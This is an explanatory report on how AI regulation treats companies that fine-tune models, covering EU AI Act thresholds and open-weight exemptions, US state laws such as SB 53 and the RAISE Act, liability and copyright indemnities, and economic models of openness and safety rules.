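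Customers often can't calculate the threshold because the provider keeps its training figures secret. If they can't estimate the model's training compute either, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. In the example, this substitute threshold is 3.3 × 10²², about a seventh of the true one. A customer who modifies a model heavily can therefore come under the rules sooner if the provider doesn't disclose its figures.

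This could matter to a company like Thomson Reuters. Its final training run used up to $450,000 of computing. At $3 per chip-hour and 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, that buys about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, above the lower substitute threshold and far below the higher one. Whether such a company counts as a provider could depend on how much Alibaba has disclosed about training Qwen3.5.

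A company that modifies a model enough to become a provider under the EU AI Act has to document only its own changes and the data it added. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the modified version is then presumed to have it too. In that case, the company must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission's *General FAQ* says companies will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances. It also says that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

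A footnote in the guidelines may matter more to closed providers than the threshold does. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, it isn't clear which of them has modified it, and the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. OpenAI keeps the weights of a tuned GPT-4.1, so it could be responsible for changes its customers chose. With Microsoft's licensed weights, the customer changes the model but Microsoft restricts where it runs, so it's less clear who is responsible. A provider can avoid the question by refusing fine-tuning, or by releasing the weights and letting the customer do the training.

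The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, which apply no matter how little the customer trained the model. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed most of these rules to 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Under the Commission's draft guidance, a system that its provider presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. Companies that sell customizable AI systems therefore have a reason to forbid some uses in their terms, even if customers could tune a model to perform well at them.

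### Which open-weight models are exempt?

The AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from part of its paperwork. They don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU don't need a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption was in place at the end of July 2026, when Mayer Brown reviewed the rules after the Omnibus, so it very probably still applied in December. It became more valuable on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

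For a model to qualify, the provider must publish its weights and information about its design and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. According to the European Commission, a licence disqualifies a model if it bans commercial use, sets limits based on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions.

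By this test, Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably fail, since large companies need a separate agreement to sell access to them. Microsoft's licensed weights clearly fail because they aren't public. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such conditions. But models with systemic risk lose the exemption whatever their licence, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has that risk. The exemption is therefore least useful for the strongest open-weight models, which compete most directly with closed ones.

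### Would the exemption persuade a provider to open its model?

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a regulator that sets a minimum level of openness, θ, and a penalty, p, for providers that fall below it. The penalty can be the cost of rules from which open models are exempt. The provider chooses an openness level ω between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open), and a specialist then decides how much to fine-tune. If the provider's share of revenue is δ and the running cost is c per unit of performance, the specialist improves the model by

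ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) ÷ 2

Greater openness makes fine-tuning cheaper, so the specialist does more of it. The provider loses licensing income but gains some reputation and passes part of the running cost to the specialist.

Each entry in the table is the smallest penalty that makes the provider comply, as a share of its profit from staying closed. The entries come from putting simple numbers into the paper's payoff formulas: an even revenue split and, per unit of performance, a running cost of 0.01 and a reputational gain of 0.1. In the paper itself, the two sides can renegotiate the split after the rule changes.

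| Openness required | Weak model (performance 0.1) | Strong model (performance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 30% | No penalty is enough |

A modest penalty is enough to get the weak model's owner to open it, and at a threshold of 0.5 the specialist then nearly triples its performance. The strong model's owner would lose money by opening its model that far, so it pays the penalty and keeps the model closed. If the penalty exceeds its profit, it leaves the market. Below that level, the penalty costs the strong model's owner money without making fine-tuning any easier.

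Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should match the threshold and the penalty to the quality of the models they want to open. By that standard, the EU's exemption is unlikely to persuade OpenAI to release its best weights, because OpenAI would lose far more in sales than it would save on paperwork. The exemption could influence a company that was undecided about releasing a weaker model.

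Under a single threshold, providers also get no regulatory relief for partial openness. A closed provider that starts to offer fine-tuning, or licenses its weights to selected customers, makes adaptation easier but still has to meet all the rules for closed models. The paper doesn't include the safety risks of openness or competition between several providers, so it can't show how open a particular model should be.

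### Do American laws reach companies that fine-tune?

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers of these "frontier models" must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the risk of contributing, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. An insurer's misdirected claims would fall far below these thresholds.

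The insurer almost certainly isn't a frontier developer, even if it tunes a frontier model and has billions in revenue. The definition covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the threshold. The case is harder for a company that starts from an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 3 × 10²⁵ of its own. The finished model has passed the threshold, but the company did only about a quarter of the training. On the most natural reading, the company isn't covered, though a court might decide otherwise.

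Under SB 53, the original developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objected that the bill seemed to make developers responsible for other people's modifications, and suggested a sentence to rule this out. The enacted section on these reports contains no such sentence, but it puts the duty on the developer that deploys the model. That should protect a company when someone else downloads and changes its weights. A closed provider is more exposed because it runs its customers' tuned versions itself. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published plans how they decide when a change is substantial, so they have some room to exclude small tuning jobs.

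New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that it has the same scope as SB 53, except that the model must have a link to New York and academic research at universities is exempt. An earlier version also covered some models made by distillation, but lawmakers removed that part, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A company is therefore not covered merely because it trains a small model on a frontier model's answers. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). It is therefore unlikely to affect ordinary fine-tuning customers.

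California nearly regulated fine-tuning directly through SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just under a third of the 10²⁶ threshold for new models, close to the proportion the EU later chose.

### What if the provider had to pay for accidents?

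The state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The final wording would determine whether a developer would be liable for the actions of a model that a customer had retrained.

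If providers had to pay for harm caused by tuned models, small fine-tuning customers could become unprofitable. One such customer, an insurer, pays $414 in its first year for a tuned GPT-4.1. If the provider keeps 40% of that as profit, it earns about $166. A one in 6,000 chance of a $1 million claim has an expected cost of about $167, enough to cancel that profit. The provider could raise its price, demand proof of insurance or refuse customers in risky fields. It would also have more reason to test tuned models carefully, since it would pay for harm that third parties otherwise bear.

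Making only the customer liable would leave the provider freer to offer fine-tuning, but the customer may know much less about the base model's weaknesses. Liability works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. For a tuned model, that could be either the customer, who chooses the examples, or the provider, who controls the original safety training.

### Does a copyright indemnity survive fine-tuning?

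Providers and their business customers already divide copyright risk by contract. Several providers promise to defend these customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, and to pay any damages. Fine-tuning complicates this promise because the customer's own training data may have caused the infringement.

OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft have differed in which legal claims they cover when a customer customizes a model. OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 excluded claims arising from fine-tuning by anyone other than OpenAI. Amazon's terms for its own models excluded a claim only if the infringement wouldn't have happened without the customer's tuning. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment could cover a customized model if the customer had the rights to its training data and used the required safeguards. The companies may have changed these older terms, so a buyer should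 check the current contract.

If the insurer trains a model on a copyrighted repair manual without permission and the model later reproduces a page, none of these promises would protect the insurer. If the model instead reproduces a newspaper article that was only in the provider's original data, Amazon's and Microsoft's terms favour the insurer. Under OpenAI's terms, the two sides might dispute whether the claim arose from the tuning. Giving the untuned model the same prompt would provide some evidence, but OpenAI could reply that tuning had made copying more likely.

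Customers who tune an open-weight model usually start with less legal protection. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences disclaim warranties and liability, so any indemnity has to come from a hosting company or an insurance policy. Copyright indemnities also don't cover ordinary mistakes by the model. If an insurance company uses a model that delays an honest claim, the company has to deal with the policyholder, whichever provider it chose.

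### When a weak safety rule backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that requiring tuned models to meet a minimum level of safety can make the finished product less safe if the government holds only the specialist that tunes the model responsible. Such a rule may seem sensible because the specialist knows how it will use the model.

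Their model adds a regulator, which announces its rule first, to the earlier bargaining game. In the simplest version, the two companies invest only in safety, revenue equals final safety, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. These are the results with an even revenue split:

| Rule | Safety added by provider | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
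|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the provider adds 0.25 of safety because the specialist won't make up for anything the provider leaves out. The rule in the second row requires a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the market produced without it. The provider no longer needs to add any safety, because the specialist must meet the requirement alone or leave the market, and staying is still barely profitable. Safety falls a little, and the specialist loses almost all its profit.

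Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version there is always some weak rule on the specialist that backfires, unless one side takes all the revenue. In a simulation with one provider and three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields. A rule that covers both sides works much better. In the third row, it doubles safety and both companies earn more. Both companies would have liked to agree to this without a rule, but each would then have gained by doing less than it promised. This could be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

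Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models one provider and several competing firms, finds no such backfiring. A rule weaker than what firms already do has no effect, and a stricter one never reduces the provider's safety spending. In the earlier example with ten firms, each firm chose the equivalent of 10,000 safety examples, so a minimum of 9,800 would change nothing. A minimum of 15,000 would make each firm buy 5,000 more examples and leave the provider's spending at $6,250. Each firm's accident losses would fall by about $3,300, but its data costs would rise by $5,000, so a very strict rule could lead firms to stop using the model.

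The two results differ mainly because the companies settle the price at different times. In the backfiring model, the provider's share is fixed before it decides how much safety work to do, so it keeps that share even if it leaves all the work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider does its safety work first and negotiates fees afterwards. If it does less, firms have to buy more data themselves and will pay less for access. Tsoy also points to the backfiring model's simpler cost formula and lack of competition between specialists.

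As in the earlier bargaining game, the assumption of a share fixed in advance best fits work that a provider does after a sale, such as testing tuned versions. A law that makes only customers responsible is therefore more likely to weaken this later work than to weaken the original safety training.

Regulating the provider can help even in Tsoy's model. If a regulator required the provider to spend $25,000 on safety data instead of $6,250, each firm would still have the equivalent of 10,000 examples, but the industry would spend less in total. Tsoy warns that too strict a requirement could drive the provider out of the market. An extension that makes the provider liable for accidents gives similar results to the main version, probably because the provider and the firms can adjust the access fee to reflect who pays.
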